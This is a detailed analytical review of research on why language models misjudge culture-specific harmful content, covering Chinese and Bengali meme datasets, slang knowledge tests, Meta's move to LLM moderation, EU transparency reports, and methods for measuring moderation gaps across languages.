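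That standard is broad. Of the 747 harmful test memes, 178 count as harmful at least partly because they spread a dispirited outlook. One such meme says that only children make choices, while adults toil "like cattle and horses". A model could interpret this meme correctly and still not classify it as harmful. Adding the dataset's definition of harm to the prompt would have been a simple way to test whether models miss such memes because they apply a different standard, but the study does not report such a test.

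### How the knowledge module works

The module searches a knowledge base of 2,870 entries on Chinese slang, insults and cultural references. The researchers started from an existing lexicon of insults and added material from Baidu Baike (an online encyclopedia), Wikipedia and subculture forums. Three native speakers sorted the terms into categories such as sexism and regional prejudice, and wrote definitions covering each term's origin, context and harmful connotations.

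For a new meme, a small language model first reads the caption and a description of the picture and suggests search terms. The module then scores each entry in two ways and adds the results:

relevance = w₁ × keyword match + w₂ × similarity of meaning

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each kind of match counts. Another model then outputs "yes" or "no" for whether each promising entry is relevant, and the module adds the entry to the prompt if the probability of "yes" is high enough. For a picture of plush toys captioned "Which vegetable dog are you?", the module retrieves an entry explaining that "vegetable dog" means someone with poor skills.

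Without fine-tuning, this background raised accuracy by 2.6 to 6.0 points in all six models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught about 86 more harmful memes and wrongly flagged only about three more acceptable ones, so the gain did not come only from stricter judgement. The opposing interpretations, however, made Qwen2.5-VL-3B much stricter. It caught 77% of harmful memes, up from 36%, but wrongly flagged 67% of acceptable ones, up from 20%, and its accuracy hardly changed.

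In the fine-tuned models, background added only 0.1 to 1.8 points. Training may have already taught them most of the relevant slang. But three of the four already had accuracies above 94% with the opposing interpretations, which left little room for improvement. The study didn't test background with fine-tuning alone, where a larger gain was possible.

### Could the added text reveal the label?

Retrieving an entry from the knowledge base can itself suggest that a meme is harmful, because many entries come from a lexicon of insults and the definitions state harmful connotations. Some entries are neutral, such as the one for snoring, but a model could still learn to associate certain kinds of definition with the harmful label.

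The researchers also added background that annotators had noted while working on the same collection of memes. If this included notes on the test memes, the module would find relevant entries more often than it would for new posts. That would exaggerate how much the module helps in practice, even though it wouldn't leak the labels.

The opposing interpretations, which raised the fine-tuned models' accuracy by 9 to 17 points, are a more serious concern. Reviewers rated the human-written harmful interpretations an average of 4.79 out of 5 for persuasiveness when the meme was harmful, but 3.27 when it was not. A model trained on these texts could learn to choose the more convincing one without understanding the meme.

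Whether this happened depends on who wrote the interpretations used in testing. The paper's formulas use the dataset's interpretations, which people wrote, but its discussion of examples refers to interpretations that the system generated. If people wrote the test interpretations, the scores of 90% to 97% show little about how the system would perform on a new meme. The improvement in untrained models when they were given background is better evidence, although those models received the interpretations too.

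### Bengali memes and background written by Gemini

A second study, *KID* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on English, Chinese and Bengali memes. Gemini 2.5 Flash described each meme and, in some versions, inserted short background notes after the people or things it named. The caption of one Bengali meme mocks "Ghotis" for still making missed calls even though they use Jio. The notes explain that Ghotis are people from West Bengal and that Jio is a telecoms company.

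The team trained and tested the model with and without these additions:

| Dataset | Meme only | With description | With description and two notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes (English) | 83.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| MAMI, misogyny (English) | 82.0% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| ToxiCN MM (Chinese) | 84.8% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| BanglaAbuseMeme (Bengali) | 75.1% | 76.1% | 90.3% |

The paper gives two accuracies for the Chinese memes with a description, 84.6% and 85.7%. The table shows the second, which comes from the same experiment as the result with notes.

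Descriptions alone made little difference except on MAMI, where they lowered accuracy. Poor reading of the picture therefore does not seem to be the main problem for this model, at least after fine-tuning. Notes raised accuracy on Bengali memes by 14 points, as one would expect if the model lacked local knowledge. But they helped more with misogyny in English memes than with Chinese memes, which a lack of local knowledge explains less well.

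The MAMI example, a meme of smiling women in a kitchen with the words "natural habitat", suggests a reason. Gemini's note describes the phrase as a dehumanising metaphor that activates a stereotype, so it gives a judgement rather than an unfamiliar fact. Li and colleagues say that Gemini only adds information at this stage and doesn't classify the meme, but this note comes close to classifying it.

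The Bengali notes may have done something similar. They raised macro-F1 by 19 points for deciding whether a meme was abusive, but by only three for identifying the kind of target. If the notes mainly explained who or what a meme referred to, one would expect a clearer gain on targets. Still, the model with notes was more accurate than Gemini, which reached 85.4% after seeing labelled examples, so it did more than reproduce Gemini's answers.

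Placing the notes directly after each reference, rather than in a glossary at the end, raised scores by about three points on four tasks that involved classifying the type or target of harm. In Bengali, the glossary gave slightly lower scores than no notes at all. So if adding background doesn't improve a model's score, that doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge.

The same study offers some evidence that unfamiliar rules cause errors. Showing Gemini labelled examples, without further training, raised its accuracy by 15 points on Hateful Memes, 18 on MAMI, six on Chinese memes and eight on Bengali ones. The gains were largest on the English datasets, although Gemini presumably knows English-language culture best, so the examples probably helped mainly by showing what each dataset counts as harmful. In the six-language study, one example per label hardly changed Gemini's average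 score, so the benefit may depend on which examples the model sees and how many.

### Do models know the references?

Harmfulness labels measure knowledge only indirectly, but CHIME, a text-only dataset of 1,458 Chinese internet phrases, tests understanding directly. Xie, Wang and colleagues took the phrases from an online encyclopedia of memes and kept those that at least one of five annotators knew (*Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?*, 2025). Human raters then judged models' explanations of 240 phrases.

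The raters fully accepted 74% of DeepSeek-V3's explanations, 54% of GPT-4o's and 34% of those from the small Qwen2.5-7B. The models were much worse at naming where a phrase came from, and none got more than 36% fully correct. Quotations, abbreviations and puns based on similar sounds were the hardest to explain. Phrases about everyday experiences were easier, probably because their wording often reveals the meaning.

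In another test, models had to choose which of five phrases completed a sentence. Xie and colleagues then repeated it with the meaning of every option in the prompt:

| Model | Without meanings | With meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.9% | 89.7% |
| People (average) | 88.6% | – |

This is the clearest evidence for a knowledge gap, because the meanings do not reveal which phrase fits the sentence. Given the meanings, GPT-4o did about as well as people who did not have them. The small Qwen model gained the most but still trailed, so knowing the meanings was not enough for it to use the phrases correctly. These models are all from 2024, and newer ones may know more of the phrases.

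### Chinese puns: reading the words but missing the joke

*PunMemeCN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 653 Chinese pun memes, including the images. In one, a fish lies in a steamer above a caption that literally means "steamed fish" but sounds like the Chinese for "truly unnecessary". GPT-4o identified the caption as a pun but gave the hidden phrase as "fighting over fish".

GPT-4o extracted 88% of the caption text in a sample of 200 memes, and most of the other models did about as well or better. Giving GPT-4o the caption as typed text raised its accuracy at identifying a meme's sentiment and target from 35% to 41%, but people scored 87%. Poor reading of the captions therefore explains only a small part of the gap between GPT-4o and people on this task.

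Pronunciation hints generally did not help. GPT-4o could already convert captions into their standard romanised pronunciation with 99% accuracy, but it often failed to find the other phrase with the same sound. Stronger models did improve when asked to describe the meme and analyse the joke before answering. An error that looks like missing knowledge can therefore also come from failing to use knowledge the model already has.

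The team also tested whether puns hide harm from detectors. The table shows the share of harmful memes that each model caught:

| Model | 300 harmful memes without a pun | 200 harmful memes with a pun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 66% |
| CLIP-MKE, specialised | 64% | 54% |
| HateCLIPper-RGCL, specialised | 61% | 44% |

The researchers selected both groups of memes using the same definition of harm, so unfamiliar rules are not an obvious explanation for the drop. They are still a possible one, because an insult made through a pun may seem milder. Performance fell less for the specialised detectors than for the general models, but Claude still caught the most pun memes. The test contained no acceptable memes, so Claude may just flag more memes in general, whether or not they are harmful.

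### Understanding a meme and judging it

In two of the three examples that *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* presents, the knowledge module found the right background but the model gave the wrong label. For the meme about working like cattle, the module retrieved an entry explaining that the idiom means a life of drudgery, but the model still treated the meme as a harmless joke. More background would hardly have helped, because the disagreement was about whether hopeless humour is harmful.

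The study also used another Qwen model to score explanations of the memes that annotators had labelled harmful. Qwen-VL-Max's explanations scored 3.83 out of 5 for soundness, close to the 4.03 for human-written ones, although the model had identified only 55% of harmful memes when asked for a label. With fine-tuning, interpretations and background, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 58% to 96%, but the soundness of its explanations rose only from 3.64 to 3.76. The judge may favour models from its own family, and data leakage may have affected the accuracy.

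Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, found a similar difference on English memes, this time with human judges. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce background explanations based on Wikipedia, then trained it on labels, and finally on borderline cases. Three students rated its explanations of hateful memes from the same test set used to measure accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy | Soundness of explanations (out of 5) |
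|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 2.14 |
| Background only | 74.7% | 3.51 |
| Background, labels and borderline cases | 83.5% | 3.67 |

Background training brought most of the improvement in explanations. The later stages added nearly nine points of accuracy but improved the explanations only slightly, so they seem to have taught the model mainly where the boundary between harmful and acceptable content lies. However, the "background only" stage also included label information, because the language model that chose what to look up had access to the correct label and the training texts included it.

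Background knowledge still improved accuracy, from 75.6% with training on labels alone to 81.9% when the model was trained on background knowledge first. Training the model to explain and label in a single answer gave a lower accuracy of 72.0%. A written explanation can therefore help a human moderator without making the model's label more accurate.

Models have also been tested on text that is harder to understand, written in Chouxiang, the style of a Chinese internet subculture. Its users replace ordinary characters with emojis, similar-sounding words or pieces of characters, sometimes to avoid censorship. In *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 text-only examples and asked models to translate them into standard Chinese and to say whether they were toxic. GPT-5.2 translated 40% perfectly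 and judged toxicity correctly in 69%.

Guessing alone could explain why the model correctly judged more expressions than it understood. The toxicity data are balanced, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. If GPT-5.2 correctly labelled every expression it translated perfectly and guessed on the other 60%, it would be right 70% of the time. The same calculation comes within two points of the actual scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, but is five points too low for Doubao-Seed-1.8, the best at detecting toxicity.

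This doesn't prove that the models were guessing. GPT-5.2 chose the correct meaning from a list 82% of the time, so it probably understood many expressions that it could not translate perfectly. Lin and colleagues could settle the question by reporting how often each model labelled expressions correctly when its translations were right and when they were wrong. In a similar comparison, CHIME found that when a model explained a phrase correctly, it also chose that phrase for the right sentence about 83% of the time.

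### Outdated training remains largely untested

None of these studies compares errors on references from before and after a model's training cutoff. CHIME's source articles date from August 2020 to September 2024, so they could support such a test, but Xie and colleagues report results only by type of phrase. A fair comparison would have to match old and new phrases for popularity, because a model can fail on an obscure phrase of any age.

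Outdated training is a plausible cause of errors on new slang, but how many it causes is unknown. The closest evidence is the small gain from Wikipedia items about recent events in the Singapore study, though GPT-4V's labels may have made that gain look smaller than it was.

### Which explanation fits which content

For regional memes that depend on slang or wordplay, missing knowledge is the explanation with the most direct support. Explaining the phrases brought GPT-4o level with people on CHIME, and background information helped all six models that had not been fine-tuned on Chinese memes. However, it closed only a small part of the gap between these models and the fine-tuned ones. The Chinese dataset's broad standard and Gemini's gains from labelled examples suggest that unfamiliar rules account for much of the rest. Differences in social norms also seemed to explain many disagreements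 between American and Indian annotators.

Poor reading of the image seems to matter less for models that read the language well. It can still be a serious problem in weaker models, and a translation can remove the meaning before the text reaches the moderation model.

For errors in applying platform rules, the best-supported explanation is that the models are unfamiliar with those rules. On Bluesky, giving the models detailed rules roughly halved their flagging rates, without any added background about the posts. But written rules are enough only when they are specific enough to decide the case. Even with each Reddit community's rules, some of which were vague, GPT-5.2 matched fewer than half of the violations to the right rule.

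Methods that supply knowledge and standards together, such as fine-tuning on local labels or retrieving a community's past decisions, cannot show which of the two the model lacked. *MemeLogos* (2026) describes another such method, which turns past meme cases into reusable rules about harm and retrieves them for new memes. Any improvement could come from learning what a symbol means or from learning that the dataset counts it as harmful.

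Testing one remedy at a time can also mislead. A note explaining the nickname "late ferry" might not help if the model classifies the insult as too mild to flag, and a rule against insulting neighbours might not help if the model hasn't learned the nickname. A researcher could then wrongly rule out both missing knowledge and unfamiliar rules as explanations. To avoid this, researchers would have to test the same memes with neither the note nor the rule, with each alone and with both, using notes that explain the reference without labelling it as harmful or harmless.

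## What moderation systems in use show

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is replacing much of its human review with large language models. The company says these models make fewer mistakes than people, but some employees say the models handle nuance badly, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be true, and Meta's published figures are too broad to show how large the language problem is.

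### Meta's move away from human reviewers

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. People would still write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and could adapt to regional slang, code words and emoji meanings.

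The 98% is the share of people online whose languages are covered. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, mistakenly describes it as 98% of the languages that people online speak. That would be a much stronger claim, because a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages could cover 98% of internet users. A system may also cover a language without moderating it well.

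Meta's early published results provide little evidence about local knowledge. Its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) follows its claim about slang and subcultures with an example of a fake sporting goods website. The system detected a real logo combined with unusually low prices and a suspicious address, which doesn't require knowledge of a subculture.

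Meta has quickly shifted content review from people to language models. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a June *Financial Times* report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta expected them to handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same report, dates the replacement of that first half to 2025, before the March announcement.

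In November, Meta employees described the results to the *Guardian* as "a mess". They said the systems often removed acceptable posts and had particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, which also made it harder for users to get mistakes corrected.

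### Which model Meta uses

Meta first used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own general model, Muse Spark, according to the *Financial Times* report. heise online adds that the training material included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. So if Meta's system works well, that is evidence for adapting general models to a platform, not for using them unadapted.

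The mistakes the employees complained about in November are equally hard to trace to a type of model, since they could have come from Gemini, Muse Spark or older classifiers still in use. Without knowing which system made each decision and what instructions it had, an outsider can't tell whether a better model or a clearer policy would have prevented the error.

### How an average can hide a language

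In response, Meta told the *Guardian* that, on average, the new systems had made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations in its own tests. Meta attributed these figures to its "latest tests" in November, but it had given the *Financial Times* the same two figures in June, so either the tests were at least five months old or newer ones had produced identical results.

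An invented example shows how the averages and the employees' complaints could both be right. Suppose human reviewers and the AI system check the same posts, most of them in widely used languages, and "mistakes" means acceptable posts wrongly removed:

| | Wrong removals, humans | Wrong removals, AI | Violations found, humans | Violations found, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 900 | 720 | 9,000 | 10,200 |
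| Small languages | 100 | 150 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

The totals match Meta's two percentages exactly. But in the small languages, the AI system makes 50% more wrong removals and finds 20% fewer violations. The share of removals that are correct rises from 91% to 93% overall and falls from 91% to 84% in the small languages.

Such differences are plausible because, in the six-language study, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed far more of the hateful memes in Bengali than in German.

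Language may not be the whole explanation. Employees hear about the cases that go wrong, and experienced people may still do better than the AI system on the hardest of these. Even if the system made 13% fewer mistakes per thousand decisions, the total number of mistakes would rise by about 30% if it made 50% more decisions. A mistake that once took a day to correct also does more damage if nobody is left to correct it.

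Neither side's evidence is strong. The employees are unnamed and gave no counts, and people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may judge the replacement harshly, while Meta has an interest in judging it favourably. Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible test, but Meta has published results for only a few policy areas and none for individual languages. The published averages also don't show what ordinary reviewers of posts in a language such as Sinhala would have decided.

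### Meta's figures since the change

Meta also publishes its enforcement precision, which it defines as "the percentage of correct removals out of all removals", as quoted by Social Media Today. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026.

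These figures are evidence against a general collapse in the quality of removals, at least up to June. Even so, about one removal in eleven on Facebook was wrong. The figures are global averages, so they could hide a decline in smaller languages, and precision does not account for violations that the systems miss.

Prevalence is the closest measure of missed violations. Meta reports that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models with the improvement. The relative drop is large, but a model can often recognise violations in this category without local knowledge.

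However, Meta was changing how it measured prevalence at the same time. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that AI tools were helping with the measurement and that the next reports would reflect this. In the same publication, Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained and organised the reviewers who label the samples. A change in labelling can therefore move a prevalence figure by about as much as the improvement on Facebook.

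Using AI to measure missed violations would be a bigger problem for culture-specific content. If similar models were used both to enforce the rules and to label the samples, an insult that neither recognised would go unpunished and be left out of the estimate of missed violations. Native speakers would have to label a random sample to find it. Meta's comparison over time also has no control group, unlike Kuaishou's live trials.

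### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry on 1 October into how companies should use language models for moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for evidence on how these models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could test and audit the system. It also asks for research on languages with little training data and on images, video and audio.

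The Board starts from the view that language models could improve moderation in smaller languages, spare reviewers from disturbing material and explain decisions better to users. It also lists known weaknesses, including sarcasm, humour, coded language, bias, invented facts and unreliable behaviour in a crisis. The hope for smaller languages conflicts with what Meta's employees describe, but the Board and the employees may be comparing different situations. A system that makes many mistakes can still improve moderation in a language that had almost none, but it can leave moderation worse in a language that loses a good local team.

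Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to the new system, so the Board could ask for error rates by language. These would be more useful than further examples from outside. The Board's final report is meant to guide the whole industry.

### Documented cases and advocacy

Civil-society groups have collected many examples of harmful posts that depend on local or coded references. These examples are good evidence that such posts exist and that platforms have mishandled some of them, but much weaker evidence about Meta's new system.

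CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, sent the Board a submission in October. One of its examples is an Instagram post with an AI-generated video of Adolf Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The text on the video is a minus sign, "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. The example documents a real code, but it is evidence against the new system only if that system reviewed the post and passed it. The video is also an easy case, because someone who has never seen the emoji used this way could work out the meaning from Hitler, Auschwitz and the number. The same emoji under an ordinary photograph of a Jewish family would better test whether a model knows the code.

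CyberWell also argues that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings, and that moderation should extend to usernames, comments and audio. A better language model would not fix either problem by itself. For example, a company can recognise that a famous account has broken its rules and still decide to leave the content up.

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital-rights groups, reviews Meta's moderation record in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. In a 2024 investigation in India, Meta received 22 test advertisements in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English that insulted Muslims or called for their elimination. It approved 14 as submitted and another three after minor changes. In Sri Lanka, a consultancy that Meta hired found that Facebook had only two people to review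 Sinhala posts around the time of the 2018 anti-Muslim riots.

These documented failures happened years before the 2026 change, while Meta still relied on human reviewers and older classifiers. APC treats them as a warning that cutting staff will make matters worse. They support part of that argument by showing the harm that can follow when a company has too few people who know a language. But the earlier standard was so low that a general model that reads Sinhala moderately well could find more violations than two people responsible for a country's posts, even if it did worse than an adequate local team. APC's prediction about the new system may still prove right.

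Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, provides a more systematic collection of cases. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that people in the European Union (EU) brought between April 2025 and March 2026 about six services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. According to MLex's *Social media platforms failed to remove hate speech in most cases* (2026), the centre found that platforms had wrongly left hate speech up in 70% of the cases it reviewed. People bring disputes when they think a platform is wrong, so the error rate among all posts must be far lower. Nearly all of the period also came before Meta's March announcement.

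### What EU law requires platforms to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires every covered service to report the accuracy and error rate of its automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. It goes further than any of the sources above by also requiring platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to break down their indicators of accuracy by each of the EU's 24 official languages.

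For years, companies chose the format of their own transparency reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) made common templates compulsory from 1 July 2025, with a report every six months. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports under the new rules from eight large platforms, covering July to December 2025.

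Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven. LinkedIn covered 22, although another passage in the study lists it as reporting by country. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of its content. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures, because a figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, while German posts are spread over several countries.

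Even if platforms complied fully with the law, their reports would leave gaps. Arabic, Turkish and Catalan have many speakers in the EU but are not official EU languages, and the law does not govern how platforms report moderation in Bengali or Sinhala outside the EU.

### What "accuracy" means in these reports

The Act does not define accuracy. The templates ask for accuracy, precision and recall. If a platform calculated all three in the usual way from the same sample, they also reveal p, the share of that sample that violates the rules:

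accuracy = 1 − p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the brackets stands for missed violations and the second for wrong flags. For TikTok, the brackets come to 0.085. Its accuracy of 0.918 means that 0.082 of the decisions were wrong, so p is about 0.96. The same calculation for all eight platforms gives very different samples:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
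|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | None possible |

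The platforms' accuracy figures are not comparable with one another. Facebook and YouTube seem to have measured accuracy on something like ordinary traffic, and TikTok on posts that were nearly all violations. Snapchat's figures cannot all come from one sample under the usual definitions, because a system with the precision and recall it reports would be at least 89% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy it reports.

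Violations made up about 1% of YouTube's sample, so a system that flagged nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube's recall suggests that the system it measured flagged almost nothing. Facebook's system could miss 48% of violations and still have near-perfect accuracy. Recall is more informative, but it depends on how thoroughly a platform looks for violations that its system missed. Bluesky's posts are public, so researchers could look for missed violations themselves.

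The overall figures cannot show whether the system performs worse in a small language than in a large one. If Maltese accounted for 0.1% of the violations in Facebook's sample, the system could miss every one of them and overall recall would fall by only about 0.0005. Comparing recall for German and Maltese would test this directly, since Facebook and Instagram report on both. The comparison would still depend on reviewers judging the Maltese posts correctly, and a company with few Maltese-speaking reviewers would have trouble measuring its own errors.

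The 2025 reports also cover Meta's systems before most of the change. Platforms had to publish their reports for January to June 2026 by the end of August. Comparing Facebook's recall in each language across the two periods would test the employees' complaints about missed nuance more directly than any global average, if Meta did not change its sampling in between.

Outsiders cannot easily check individual decisions. The eight platforms sent 630 million records of moderation actions to a public EU database in the second half of 2025, but the records describe each action without identifying the post. Trujillo and colleagues point out that Facebook and Instagram marked none of their records as fully automated, even though their reports describe extensive automation. A researcher therefore can't use the database to sample Meta's automated removals and ask local speakers whether they agree. The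 database also omits posts that Meta's systems wrongly left up.

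## How to measure the gap across languages and communities

Outsiders can't check most of a platform's decisions, but they can run models on posts they have collected. A good test would measure how much worse a general model does than a specialised one on a community's own posts, and how much of that gap exists because the posts are local. Most studies have measured only the overall gap, often with translated content, labels written by a model, or very few harmful items.

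### Setting up the comparison

The posts should come from the language and community being tested, unlike the translated memes that Bui and colleagues used. Researchers should also limit how many posts come from one account or share one template, so that fifty versions of a joke don't count as fifty tests of a model's knowledge.

People from the community should label the posts, preferably people who live there now, because those who have moved abroad may judge differently. Bui and colleagues at first required labellers to live there but had to relax the rule for India and China when they ran out of recruits.

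Researchers also have to decide whether to ask annotators if a post breaks the platform's rules or if people in the community would find it hateful, because the answers can differ. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 240,000 random tweets and told them to follow written guidelines strictly. Strict guidelines suit a test of rule enforcement, but a test of sensitivity to a community's norms needs the annotators' own judgement. Asking both questions about each post would show where the rules and the community differ.

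Every model should receive the policy that the annotators used, because changing the definition can matter more than changing the model. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate, and by that definition 1.0% of German tweets were hateful. Tonneau and colleagues later audited tweets from the same day using Twitter's policy, which does not list political groups as protected, and found that 0.25% of the German tweets were hateful. A specialised model learns the definition from its training labels, so for a fair comparison the general model needs it in the prompt.

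Both models should also get the same inputs, including any user comments or transcript the specialised model reads. Researchers should count refusals and unusable answers separately, since treating them as "acceptable" makes a model look more lenient than it is.

Researchers should report misses and false flags separately, and set each model's cut-off on posts outside the test set so that all the models wrongly flag about the same share of acceptable content. Recall can then be compared fairly, because no model gains just by flagging more. If a general model returns only a label, researchers can use the probability of its "yes" answer as a score, or ask it many times and count the "yes" answers.

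Finally, the models should be current, and the report should record their versions and the test date, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Tonneau and colleagues warn that Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, may have improved since earlier researchers tested it. The specialised model should also be current, such as a recent open model trained on the local labels.

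### Estimating the cultural part of a gap

Since training on labelled examples helps with English memes too, the estimate has to subtract the English gap:

cultural part = (S_local − G_local) − (S_English − G_English)

Here S is the specialised model's recall and G is the general model's, with both models set to the same false positive rate. The following numbers are invented:

| Recall at a 5% false positive rate (invented) | Specialised | General, with policy | Difference |
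|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali memes | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| English memes | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Cultural part | | | 0.11 |

Seven of the 18 points would come from advantages that training gives even in English, such as learning how strictly the annotators applied the policy. The other 11 would be due to the Bengali language and culture.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the two halves of the comparison match. Both specialised models should start from the same base model and be trained on the same number of examples, and the two sets of memes should have a similar mix of harms. If the English model were trained on four times as many memes as the other, its lead over the general model would probably be larger, and the formula would understate the cultural part.

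The formula doesn't separate culture from language, since a model may simply read Bengali poorly. Comparing countries that share a language helps, and HateDay allows this because it includes English-speaking countries. The next table applies the formula to its published results for text classifiers, using average precision, a summary of precision across all cut-offs:

| Average precision, in per cent | Nigeria | India | United States |
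|---|---|---|---|
| Best open specialised classifier | 30.9 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 2.6 | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| Difference | 28.3 | −5.6 | 4.9 |
| Difference minus the American one | 23.4 | −10.5 | – |

Differences in policy could explain much of why local training seems to help enormously in Nigeria and do harm in India. The HateDay guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train the Nigerian classifier, so that classifier was trained on the right policy. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues list for India detect abusive language, a broader category than hate. Average precision also depends on how common hate is, and hate was more than five times as common in the Indian sample as in the Nigerian one. The formula therefore needs matched definitions and a measure that does not depend on prevalence.

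The formula also gives every percentage point of recall equal weight, wherever it falls on the scale. Suppose training raises recall from 0.92 to 0.96 in English and from 0.60 to 0.80 in Bengali. The cultural part would be 16 points, even though training halved the misses in both languages. Publishing all four recall figures lets readers see both results.

### Splitting a gap by adding information

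To find out what the general model lacks, researchers can add the policy, labelled examples and background knowledge to its prompt and see how much of the gap closes. The result depends on the order in which they add them. Here are invented results for 100 harmful Bengali memes, at the same false positive rate throughout:

| Added to the prompt (invented results) | Harmful memes caught |
|---|---|
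| Nothing beyond the names of the labels | 58 |
| Policy | 62 |
| Examples | 66 |
| Background | 60 |
| Policy and examples | 68 |
| Policy and background | 74 |
| Examples and background | 76 |
| All three | 78 |

A researcher who added the policy first, then examples, then background would credit the policy with 4 memes, examples with 6 and background with 10. Another who added background first, then the policy, then examples would credit background with 2, the policy with 14 and examples with 4. Both start at 58 memes and finish at 78, but the first would recommend a glossary to supply background, while the second would recommend a clearer policy.

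This happens because a model may need to know both the reference and the rule before it flags a meme, as with the "late ferry". Labelled examples give some of the same information as the background and the policy, so once the model has examples and background, adding the written policy helps it flag only 2 more memes.

Testing all eight combinations avoids the problem. If a report needs a single figure for each addition, it can average over the six possible orders, which gives 4.7 memes for the policy and 7.7 each for examples and background. The full table is more useful to a moderation team because it shows that background contributes 2 memes alone and 12 once the model has the policy. Majumdar and colleagues tested policy text and past decisions only separately on Bluesky posts, so their results can't show how much the two overlap.

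Each addition also needs a control. People who haven't seen the label should write the background notes, so the notes don't give it away. Running the same model with notes on unrelated references, or with examples from another language, would show how much of the benefit comes from local content. Researchers should repeat all of this in English. If background helps as much with English memes as with Bengali ones, a lack of Bengali knowledge is not the main reason it helps.

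### What prevalence does to the same model

The share of flags that are correct depends on recall r, the false positive rate f and the prevalence p:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a model has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and reviews 10,000 posts from each of three streams:

| Harmful share | Harmful posts caught | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
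|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 94% | 88% | 0.87 |
| 2.7% | 216 of 270 | 487 of 9,730 | 31% | 95% | 0.71 |
| 0.29% | 23 of 29 | 499 of 9,971 | 4% | 95% | 0.53 |

The 2.7% is the share of random Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues report as harmful. The 0.29% is the average share of tweets that broke Twitter's hate policy in the eight languages Tonneau and colleagues studied. The model is equally good at telling harmful posts from acceptable ones in all three streams, but more than two thirds of its flags in the second are wrong. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall to 2.2% in the second stream and about 0.2% in the third.

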